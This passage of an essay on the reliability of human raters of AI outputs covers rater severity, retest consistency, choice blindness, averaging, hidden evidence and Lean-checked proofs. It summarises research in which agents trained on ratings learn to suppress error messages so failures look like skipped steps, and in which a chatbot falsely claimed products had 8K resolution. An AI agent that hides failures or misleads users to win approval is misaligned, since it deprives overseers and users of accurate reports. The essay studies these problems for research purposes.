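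Most raters were close to average in severity. Three were consistently more lenient than the others, and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also kept to the middle of the scale. This shows in the rater's thresholds, because someone who avoids the ends of the scale has to be unusually impressed to give a 7 and unusually disappointed to give a 1.

The correction changed the ranking of the models. On raw averages, the best model was T5, which was trained on human-written examples, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had given one of these two models many of its scores.

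The new ranking is less certain than the differences between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because a joint version didn't work, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. They call their results a proof of concept. The model also measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If all 15 had overlooked the same factual errors, only a comparison with gold labels could have revealed it.

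The simpler version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one set of thresholds for all raters, so it captures severity but not a habit of staying in the middle of the scale. Most versions also treat each rater's severity as fixed, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) argues that severity and consistency may depend on the order in which a person rates the items. A rater who becomes stricter over an afternoon gives the same answer a lower score at five o'clock than at two. The lens model equation counts this drift as inconsistency, but the drift isn't random, and a researcher who has recorded the rating order can correct for it.

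### When people judge the same thing twice

Few annotation projects deliberately repeat items, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had scored two very similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets used a 100-point scale. The researchers used software to score the similarity of two prompts, where 1 means identical, and included pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart. By this definition, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

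These percentages are not retest results. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had the same prompt and answer, and in only 44 of those 65 did both answers come from the same model. In nearly all of the other 71, the person had scored two different answers to the same prompt and may have had good reason to prefer one. A robustness check on 43,933 PRISM pairs, at the same similarity threshold, gave a rate of 55%. This larger pool probably contains many more pairs of different answers to the same prompt.

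The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, so a large gap between the scores may be correct. In one of these, one prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 and the other asked the same about teenagers. The other three pairs are a better test because their prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

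Ghafouri and colleagues treat a gap of more than 15 points as more than ordinary noise, because 15 points is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. But if those shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third will exceed one standard deviation, whether people are steady or erratic. The average gap is therefore more informative than the share of pairs above the threshold. Across all the similar pairs, the average gap was 24 points in PRISM and 16 in PluriHarms.

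The 44 exact repeats from PRISM are the clearest cases of inconsistency, since the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The researchers sorted them into four groups.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
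| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

To classify a case, the researchers considered the content, the quality of the answer, the scores, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an answer. They concluded that nobody could have one for greetings and thanks, so it isn't surprising that all 18 such cases ended up in the first group. They acknowledge that the classification is their interpretation of what people were thinking. They examined only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

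All four groups lower consistency in the equation, but they need different remedies. Someone who scores the Kanye West answer for its balance one day and for its evasiveness another has changed the weights they give those qualities, which clearer instructions might prevent. Even with clearer instructions, raters will still have no view on "Hi there! How can I help you today?", so it would be better not to ask them to rate it.

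Three other studies from 2026 also planned for people to judge the same outputs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of cases. This happened in 74% of cases where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". That difference is plausible, but it could be due to chance, since there were only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences.

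In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much steadier judgments. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each saw three pairs again, with the order of the answers reversed. All 72 repeated ratings were within one point of the original, and 53 were identical. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people twice scored how much the sections of 50 research papers contributed, and the scores from the two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.89.

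Several differences between the studies help explain the results:

- **Time.** Qiu and colleagues repeated a pair in the same session, with as few as 12 others in between, which leaves less time to forget than three days do.
- **Task.** People may find it easier to judge how similar two answers are than which one they prefer, especially when the same model wrote both.
- **Measure.** On a five-point scale, even two random ratings are within one point of each other 52% of the time. A vote between two answers has no near misses, so a small change of mind can reverse it.
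- **Range.** Correlations are higher when the items differ widely, as the sections of a research paper may well do.

These figures can be put on one scale if we assume that the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve. A retest correlation of r then means that people choose the same side both times in 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of comparisons. The 68% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, and a correlation of 0.89 corresponds to 85%. The highest consistency possible for the people who compared ChatGPT answers is the square root of 0.54, or 0.73, which is close to the average of 0.77 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for tasks without learning. This estimate is very rough, because 75 comparisons are compatible with values from about 0.46 to 0.87, and the calculation ignores the option of calling the two answers about the same.

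Qiu and colleagues' data also show that raters who are consistent with themselves can disagree with one another. When rating meaning, individual annotators repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases, but agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of this disagreement probably came from different ideas of what makes two answers similar, so asking each annotator again would do little to resolve it.

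### Choice blindness

Psychologists call it choice blindness when people don't notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. In a well-known earlier experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and most didn't notice when the researchers handed them the one they had rejected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a public RLHF dataset. After ten of the choices, participants had to justify their choice on a new page that displayed the answer they had chosen. In four of those ten cases, the page instead displayed only the answer they had rejected, with a heading identifying it as their choice.

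Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this was not the answer they had chosen; criticising the displayed answer wasn't enough. Eleven of the 50 participants objected in this way. Another nine evidently noticed but said nothing at the time, because they described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, bringing the number who showed some awareness of it to 20. Other participants wrote justifications that fitted their original choice better than the displayed answer, so they may have remembered something about that choice without realising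 it was missing.

Wu's experiment shows that a written justification is weak evidence that a vote was carefully considered. Participants justified choices they had never made, and they wrote as much and as quickly as they did for their real choices. NVIDIA required justifications for HelpSteer3-Preference, and many companies might treat them as a safeguard. The experiment doesn't measure consistency, because nobody made the same choice twice. The swap came after the vote, so a person could vote the same way every time and still fail to notice the swap.

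### Averaging and its limit

The standard remedy for inconsistency is to average several ratings of the same output. If the raters have the same weights and independent lapses, averaging leaves the part of their scores that comes from the cues unchanged and divides the variance of their lapses by the number of raters, n. The consistency of the average is therefore:

√(R_s² / (R_s² + (1 − R_s²)/n))

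The rater in the two-cue example has an R_s² of 0.45. The table shows the consistency of the average multiplied by that rater's knowledge (0.707) and by task predictability (0.632).

| Raters averaged | Consistency | Accuracy (r_a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.671 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.401 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.422 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.445 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.447 |

Five raters get about two thirds of the possible gain, and the next 95 add less than the first four did. No number of raters can exceed 0.447, because they all give polish twice as much weight as support. One equally inconsistent rater with the correct weights would reach 0.424, slightly more than ten of these raters together. A company that pays for ten votes per answer might do better to pay for five and spend the rest on finding out which cues its raters misjudge.

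A majority vote on whether a claim is true works the same way, and so does averaging one person's repeated ratings, provided the person has forgotten the earlier ones.

When raters have different weights, averaging their ratings can also improve knowledge. Suppose a second rater is as erratic as the first but gives support twice as much weight as polish. This rater alone has an accuracy of 0.42. The average of the two raters reaches 0.44, because their combined weights are equal, which is closer to the correct ratio than the first rater's weights. The average of two raters of the second kind would reach 0.49. Combining different raters helps when they err in different directions, but finding raters who err less can help more.

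Averaging corrects for differences in raters' leniency only if the same people score everything. If each model has its own panel, larger panels reduce the difference in strictness between them. If the panels share some raters, an item response model can correct for that difference with fewer ratings.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Ghafouri and colleagues dispute an assumption behind all these calculations, that lapses are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. When they split the PluriHarms annotators in half by consistency, the more consistent half rated the prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Across individuals, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65. If less consistent raters really are more permissive, averaging everyone's ratings makes dangerous requests look safer than the more consistent raters think they are.

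The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

For these results, however, the researchers measured inconsistency without having anyone rate the same output twice. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's scores. A high ratio may come from careless rating or from careful distinctions between mild and serious prompts on the same theme.

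The correlation of −0.65 could arise even if every annotator were consistent. Suppose one annotator scores five prompts about weapons 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, and both would give the same scores again. The second annotator is more permissive, and their scores vary far more within the theme because the first annotator's scores are all close to the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's overall variance may not remove this effect, since the strict annotator can still give low scores to harmless prompts on other themes.

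Random lapses by raters don't cancel out near the ends of a scale with a top and a bottom. Suppose a prompt deserves a 95, but a rater answers at random a fifth of the time, and those random answers average 50. The expected rating is 0.8·95 + 0.2·50, or 86. A prompt that deserves a 5 gets 14 on average. Averaging a thousand such raters makes the result more precise but doesn't correct this pull towards the middle. The pull may barely change how the prompts rank, but a developer who blocks everything rated above 90 would let the first prompt through.

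The reworded prompts in PluriHarms illustrate both possibilities. 22% of annotators scored two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were only a point apart because the individual differences cancelled out. For the two versions of the reactor request, 24% of annotators had gaps that large, and the averages were 15 points apart. Averaging the scores of about 90 people did not remove the effect of the wording, because many of them had reacted to it in the same direction.

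In the equation's terms, the wording of the reactor request is a cue that people weight too heavily, which is a problem of knowledge. It looks like inconsistency only because the researchers treated the two prompts as the same item. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could argue that "ignoring alarms" makes the first version sound more reckless than the second.

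### Making each rater steadier

Averaging is expensive, so an alternative is to try to make individual raters more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking about specific qualities separately, or telling raters which quality takes priority when an answer is accurate but badly written. This should help raters who would otherwise weight these qualities differently from one day to the next. The researchers also recommend an "unsure" option and a choice between acceptable and unacceptable for greetings and other routine replies. They did not test any of these changes.

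Another way to make comparisons clearer is to discard the close ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward models only on comparisons where people had called one answer "much better", because slight preferences were less repeatable. This makes the remaining votes more consistent without making the raters any more consistent, and it removes the hard cases from the test.

How the page presents the evidence may also matter. In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, in tasks with more than three cues, consistency averaged 0.83 when the experimenters gave people the cue values and 0.75 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves. A rating page that states whether each source supports the answer might therefore make raters more consistent. But people who found or inferred the cues themselves had better knowledge (0.80 against 0.67) and higher accuracy (0.62 against 0.46). The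 two groups faced different tasks, so the presentation may not have caused these gaps, but they are a reason not to judge a new page by consistency alone.

Repeating items helps to find the raters who need attention, though it doesn't make anyone more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the first rating and the repeat. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents per rating. Repeating 5% of the items gives each annotator 100 repeats and adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. If the retest correlation is 0.61, as for the rater who secretly checks the sums, 100 repeats give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.72. Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough, but 20 would give an interval from 0.23 to 0.83, which is too wide to exclude someone fairly.

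Companies can't easily predict who will be consistent. Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained almost none of the differences in their measure of inconsistency, although that measure has the flaws described above. Past consistency is a better predictor. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, people who were more consistent in the first block of judgments mostly remained so in the last (a correlation of 0.74). A trial task with repeated items could be more useful for hiring than a questionnaire.

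Karelaia and Hogarth's experts were slightly more consistent than novices, averaging 0.83 against 0.79, though the difference was statistically significant only after controls for the task. They had no other advantage, and were no more accurate overall. Accuracy is proportional to consistency when residual agreement is zero, so raising consistency from 0.79 to 0.83 increases accuracy by only 5%, for example from 0.40 to 0.42. A difference that small is hard to detect when comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

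These experts were not rating AI outputs, and an expert may also have knowledge that no list of cues includes. But a company that hires experts only for their consistency is probably overpaying. In the two-cue example, averaging two raters' scores raises consistency from 0.67 to 0.79, and that gain of 0.12 is about three times the gap between novices and experts.

Inconsistency may also depend on the task. Karelaia and Hogarth found no relation between consistency and task predictability in laboratory studies, but in field studies the two correlated at 0.52, so people tended to be more consistent when the cues were better guides to the truth. Perhaps people who can't find good evidence rely on whatever catches their attention that day. If so, some of the inconsistency in ratings of AI answers comes from missing evidence, and giving raters better evidence would improve both task predictability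 and consistency.

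## Task predictability: when the visible evidence does not settle the answer

A rater who weights the cues correctly and consistently will still make mistakes if the visible evidence doesn't settle the answer. Task predictability, R_e, measures this limit on accuracy. It depends on both the task and the available cues, so it can change when the rater sees more evidence, even if the correct answers stay the same.

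Suppose the company in the two-cue example adds a third cue to its rating page, an automatic check of each answer's figures against a database. The check has a validity of 0.5 and is unrelated to support and polish. The ceiling on accuracy rises from 0.632 to √(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.806. Whether the rater's accuracy gets any closer to that ceiling depends on how the rater uses the check.

| | R_e | G | R_s | r_a |
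|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support and polish only | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.30 |
| Check added, rater ignores it | 0.806 | 0.555 | 0.671 | 0.30 |
| Check added, rater gives it a weight of 0.4 | 0.806 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.50 |

The check helps only a rater who uses it, as with the unchecked sums in the earlier example. Using it raises the rater's accuracy to 0.50 if it takes the place of some of the rater's lapses. If the lapses stay as large as they were, accuracy is about 0.46, which is still slightly higher than the 0.447 that an unlimited number of these raters could reach by averaging their scores without the check.

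Evidence can fall short because the rater can't see the decisive facts, because the criterion depends on future events, or because people haven't agreed on the criterion. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports all three problems in interviews with three psychiatrists who had rated chatbot answers about mental health. The psychiatrists knew nothing about the user's age or support at home, so each had to imagine the reader. One worried that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and doubted that a correct rating existed.

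### Evidence the rater can't see

People who rate an AI agent's work often see only a log or summary of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when developers train an agent on such ratings. In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a setting that suppresses error messages. If a normal installation fails, the log contains an error, but if an installation with suppressed errors fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it.

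Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation scores 10 points, skipping CUDA 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure hidden from the user −8. Half of all attempts fail. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent skipped the step, so the rater's expected score for that log is 0.25·(−8) + 0.75·0, or −2.

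| Agent's habit | True average value | Average value as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs with errors suppressed | (10 − 8)/2 = 1 | (10 − 2)/2 = 4 |

Training on this rater's preferences will teach the agent to suppress errors, although the user would be better off with an agent that doesn't. The preference reverses only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 62.5%. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their version of the example, and small training experiments with a simulated rater matched it.

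Their general result rests on a simple model of the rater. On seeing a log, the rater considers every run that could have produced it and averages the true values of those runs, weighted by how likely each one seems. The rater then tends to choose the run with the higher average. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF learns this apparent value in place of the true one, provided the same run always produces the same log. Suppose training then yields an agent that looks best but isn't. Compared with an agent that is best but doesn't look it, the trained agent must do at least one of two things:

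- **Deceptive inflation:** it looks better partly because raters overestimate its work by more.
- **Overjustification:** it reduces how much raters underestimate its work, but does less valuable work as a result.

A second example illustrates overjustification. The agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and by default a successful installation shows no message. A suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to produce long, detailed logs that the user doesn't want.

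The lens model, which Lang and colleagues don't use, helps separate two problems in the CUDA example. The log limits task predictability, because no rater can tell a skipped step from a hidden failure. That alone doesn't reward hiding. As Lang and colleagues point out, a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would value its runs correctly on average, even without seeing them. Raters reward hiding only if they also have a wrong belief about what an empty log means, which is a failure of knowledge. If earlier agents mostly left the log empty because they had skipped the step, the raters' estimate of 25% may have been good until the new agent learned to suppress errors.

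Developers who knew exactly what the rater believed could sometimes correct for the rater's blind spots. In the NumPy example, they could work out from the votes what the rater really values. In the CUDA example they couldn't, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. They could infer only an average value for those two cases, so they couldn't learn that the rater would object to one of them. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings. Corrected training found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, while ordinary training found it in none.

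Raters may also lack facts about the user. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgements of whether chatbot answers to health questions met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For some of the questions, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether anything was uncertain and why. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, which would raise a 15% chance of disagreement to 31%. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were the same as for questions with no uncertainty.

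This suggests that supplying the missing facts would resolve some disputes that look like differences of medical opinion, but not most, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result also covers only agreement, and physicians who agree about an uncertain medical question can all be wrong.

### Outcomes that lie in the future

Whether advice is good may depend on what happens after someone follows it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies this with chatbots that recommend products to simulated shoppers. Each shopper needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the products only from the chatbot. The score is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper pays.

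When another language model played the shopper and rated the conversation immediately, training raised the ratings but worsened the true outcomes, which eventually averaged below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the simulated shopper rated the conversation after learning how the purchase had turned out, training improved both the ratings and the outcomes. An online study with real participants also favoured the chatbots trained with hindsight.

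In this experiment, however, the decisive facts already existed. The chatbot had a table of product features that the shopper couldn't see, so the shopper's problem was closer to the hidden log than to an unknown future. No such table exists for a psychiatrist rating a reply to someone in distress. Liang and colleagues suggest showing raters simulated outcomes. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the chatbot's incentive to make outcomes sound better than they will be, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulation. This helps with training, but the simulation can't give the rater more information about a particular user than the simulator has.

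The surer remedy is to wait and record what happened, as Yang, Thompson and colleagues did when they checked nurses' judgments against patients' later deterioration. The ceiling will still be below 1, because some outcomes depend on chance. If a symptom is harmless in 99 of 100 people, a rater who approves an answer calling it probably harmless has judged well, even in the one case that goes badly. An individual outcome is a noisy gold label, so a researcher needs many of them to assess the rater.

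### When the criterion isn't settled

Sometimes no further fact would settle the rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could consider more than one rating correct because the criterion, typically something like toxicity, has several valid interpretations. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where raters lack the context to tell what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. More context can resolve ambiguity, so it is a case of hidden evidence, but vagueness remains until someone decides what the word should mean.

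Most rating pages make raters choose one answer, which hides whether they would have accepted another. Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 could accept either but choose "no" when they have to pick. The comment gets 40 votes for "yes" and 60 for "no". Another comment could get the same votes from 40 people who accept only "yes" and 60 who accept only "no". Yet 80 people in the first group would accept the label "toxic", compared with 40 in the second.

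*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that forced choices can't distinguish such groups, even if no rater ever makes a mistake. It proposes asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that when developers use forced-choice ratings to choose an AI judge, the chosen judge can perform up to 31% worse than one chosen with their method.

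Several answers can also be equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, collected 25 human ratings per item. People often preferred different answers, but the average ratings were similar. The scores of AI judges and reward models tracked human ratings less closely on such answers.

Experts don't necessarily share a criterion either. In Jafari and colleagues' study, three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practising, then rated 360 answers from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on eight qualities using five-point scales. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. Their scores were furthest apart on answers about hallucinations and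 suicide, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, and closest on answers about ADHD, with 0.46.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", or how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. In the interview, this expert said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, and few answers included one. Another expert was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores doesn't represent any expert's judgment.

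The interviews support this, but the agreement figures probably overstate the conflict. This type of intraclass correlation drops when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the answers identically, and these two experts' average ratings on boundaries differed by 1.7 points. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much their own ratings would have varied if they had repeated the task. Still, the results make it hard to attribute the disagreement to a lack of expertise or to carelessness alone.

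One could object that nobody misjudges such items, because a psychiatrist who applies one defensible standard isn't wrong just because another defensible standard gives a different answer. This objection holds for the equation. Accuracy, r_a, needs a criterion, and using the three experts' average as the gold label would count a difference in standards as an error by whoever is furthest from that average.

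But raters can still make mistakes on these items. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the answers a rater endorses from the rater's "stable response set", the answers they would consistently endorse if they did the task carefully. A psychiatrist who requires an answer to include an explicit reminder, but overlooks the one in its last line, has misjudged the answer by their own standard. A rater can also be wrong about a fact that matters under every standard, such as whether the answer gives the number of a crisis line. A rater who is certain that no competent colleague would accept an answer is making a prediction that a survey of colleagues could refute.

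A company can turn that last point into a usable criterion by asking what share of psychiatrists would find an answer acceptable. That question has a definite answer, and the equation applies to it. But a large share of experts can accept a false answer, so this criterion is a poor substitute for a factual gold label when one is available.

### Estimating the ceiling

A researcher can find out how much the visible evidence allows by looking for the judge who makes the best use of it. If any person, model or simple rule reaches an accuracy of 0.55 from the rating page alone, then the page allows at least 0.55:

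best possible accuracy from the evidence ≥ r_a of any judge who uses only that evidence

The left-hand side covers every way of using the page, including ones that no weighted sum can represent, so it is at least as high as R_e for any list of cues taken from that page.

For the original pairs in *JudgmentBench*, always picking the longer answer gives a bound close to 1, far above the lawyers' accuracy. The text was almost always enough to tell which level the researchers had intended, so missing evidence can't explain the lawyers' errors. The bound applies only to identifying the intended level in those pairs.

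The bound holds only if the judge uses only what the raters see. A model that has memorised the script of *The Wizard of Oz* could settle the dispute about Dorothy's line, but its success wouldn't show that the two answers contained enough evidence. The researcher should also test the judge on new outputs. If the judge is chosen as the best of 20 models on a small sample, its score on that sample will be partly luck, and the bound will be too high.

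A low estimate of a task's predictability proves much less than a high one, because a better judge may exist. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would dispute. Predictions from features such as answer length had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and predictions from a numerical representation of the full text were no better than chance. They conclude that the disagreement is largely structural. But they also cite researchers who predicted experts' disagreement about eye scans with an AUC of 0.78. That task was more standardised, which may be why prediction worked better, but a reader with more medical knowledge might also find signals in the HealthBench cases that these methods missed.

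A weighted sum can even miss a pattern that settles the answer completely. Suppose a calculation has two places where a sign error can occur, each with a probability of one half, and two sign errors cancel out. The result is then wrong only if there is exactly one error. Each error on its own is unrelated to whether the result is right, so a regression on the two cues would give an R_e of zero, even though anyone who counted the errors would judge the result correctly every time.

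To show that evidence is insufficient, a researcher needs cases in which the evidence is the same but the criterion differs. The empty log is one example, since a skipped step and a hidden failure both produce it. The psychiatrists described another when they said that the same reply could suit one patient and harm another. Even a highly skilled rater who sees only the reply cannot tell which effect it will have.

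### More access and narrower questions

More time helps when the rater can get the missing evidence, for example by opening a cited source. A rater who has only an empty log will learn nothing by studying it longer, and needs access to the computer itself or a complete record of the run. Search tools can also help raters find outside evidence.

Full access is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on the full record with many based on the log. The CUDA example gives an idea of how many full-record ratings developers might need. Suppose raters inspect a share q of the runs with empty logs. A hidden failure seems to be worth −8 when they inspect it and −2 when they don't, so if training averages the two, the agent that suppresses errors appears to be worth 4 − 3q. This falls below the normal agent's 2.5 only if q is more than one half. Fewer inspections would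 be enough if they also taught raters to distrust empty logs.

It would help to know in advance which outputs need this attention. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people agreed more about which of two responses was better when AI ratings separated the two clearly. The researchers suggest using AI ratings to decide which comparisons need more human raters. But more raters won't help if none of them can see the deciding fact, so some of the money might be better spent on giving one rater full access to the evidence. A clear difference in AI ratings doesn't guarantee that a case is easy either, because the same cue may mislead both people and models.

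Another remedy is to ask raters narrower questions, such as "Does the answer state that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" Raters can answer both from the text, and the two psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries could probably agree on both. They would still disagree about which one matters, but a developer could see that disagreement and make the choice openly.

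HealthBench offers some indirect support. Its physicians decided whether an answer met a stated criterion, and differences in their overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study used broader five-point scales and differed much more in strictness. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the type of question may not explain this gap.

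Narrow questions don't remove disagreement, either. HealthBench's physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two people who ticked "met" at random that often would disagree in 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5%, which is better but not dramatically so. Criteria that called for value judgments led to more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording of the criteria explained little of the disagreement. Narrow questions can also leave out what matters most, as the rubrics in *JudgmentBench* may have done.

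For computer code, a test can replace part of the rater's judgment. A rater who can't tell whether a function sorts lists correctly can run it on a thousand lists. Passing the test is a strong cue that the function is correct, but only for the inputs tested.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. The text of a complete proof settles whether it is valid, so the ceiling on an ideal reader's accuracy is 1, but most readers lack the time and expertise to get anywhere near it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a trust bottleneck because no researcher can personally verify every result.

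About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, says that it relies on a small trusted core and that other software can check exported proofs independently. If the code contains a complete proof of the paper's theorem and passes this check, a rater doesn't need to follow the argument. Such a proof is stronger evidence of correctness than any other cue in this field, including the paper's style, its author's reputation and the rater's own impression of the proof.

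The code confirms a paper's result only if it proves what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, lists questions to ask before relying on AI-generated code, including whether the theorem in the code matches the theorem in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code never states the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture.

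A rater who treats the presence of code as decisive would therefore give it too much weight in about 13% of these cases, where the theorems may well be true but the code isn't the evidence for them. The opposite mistake is to distrust papers without code. OpenAI retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had code, but they make up less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without it.

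Comparing the two statements is much less work than checking a proof, and it is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but mistakes are still possible. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

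Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. The author declined to vouch for the proof until the code compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By November, nobody had systematically gone through the blog's questions for many of the OpenAI papers, though the author saw no reason to expect failures.

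This kind of evidence is getting easier to get. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. But verification only settles whether a proof is correct. It adds little when raters are judging how interesting or useful a theorem is, and most of what people ask chatbots has no formal statement to prove.

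### Letting raters answer "cannot tell"

When better evidence isn't available, a rater should be able to answer "cannot tell". Suppose the visible evidence settles 60% of the answers, and the rater recognises which ones. If the rater must give a verdict on every answer and guesses the rest, getting half of them right, 80% of the verdicts will be correct, but nobody reading them will know which were guesses. If the rater can answer "cannot tell", the verdicts on the 60% will all be correct, and someone with access to more evidence can check the other 40%.

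Guerdan and colleagues simulated the effect of adding a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" were reasonable. One rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three without it. The simulated raters in this comparison made no errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller with real people.

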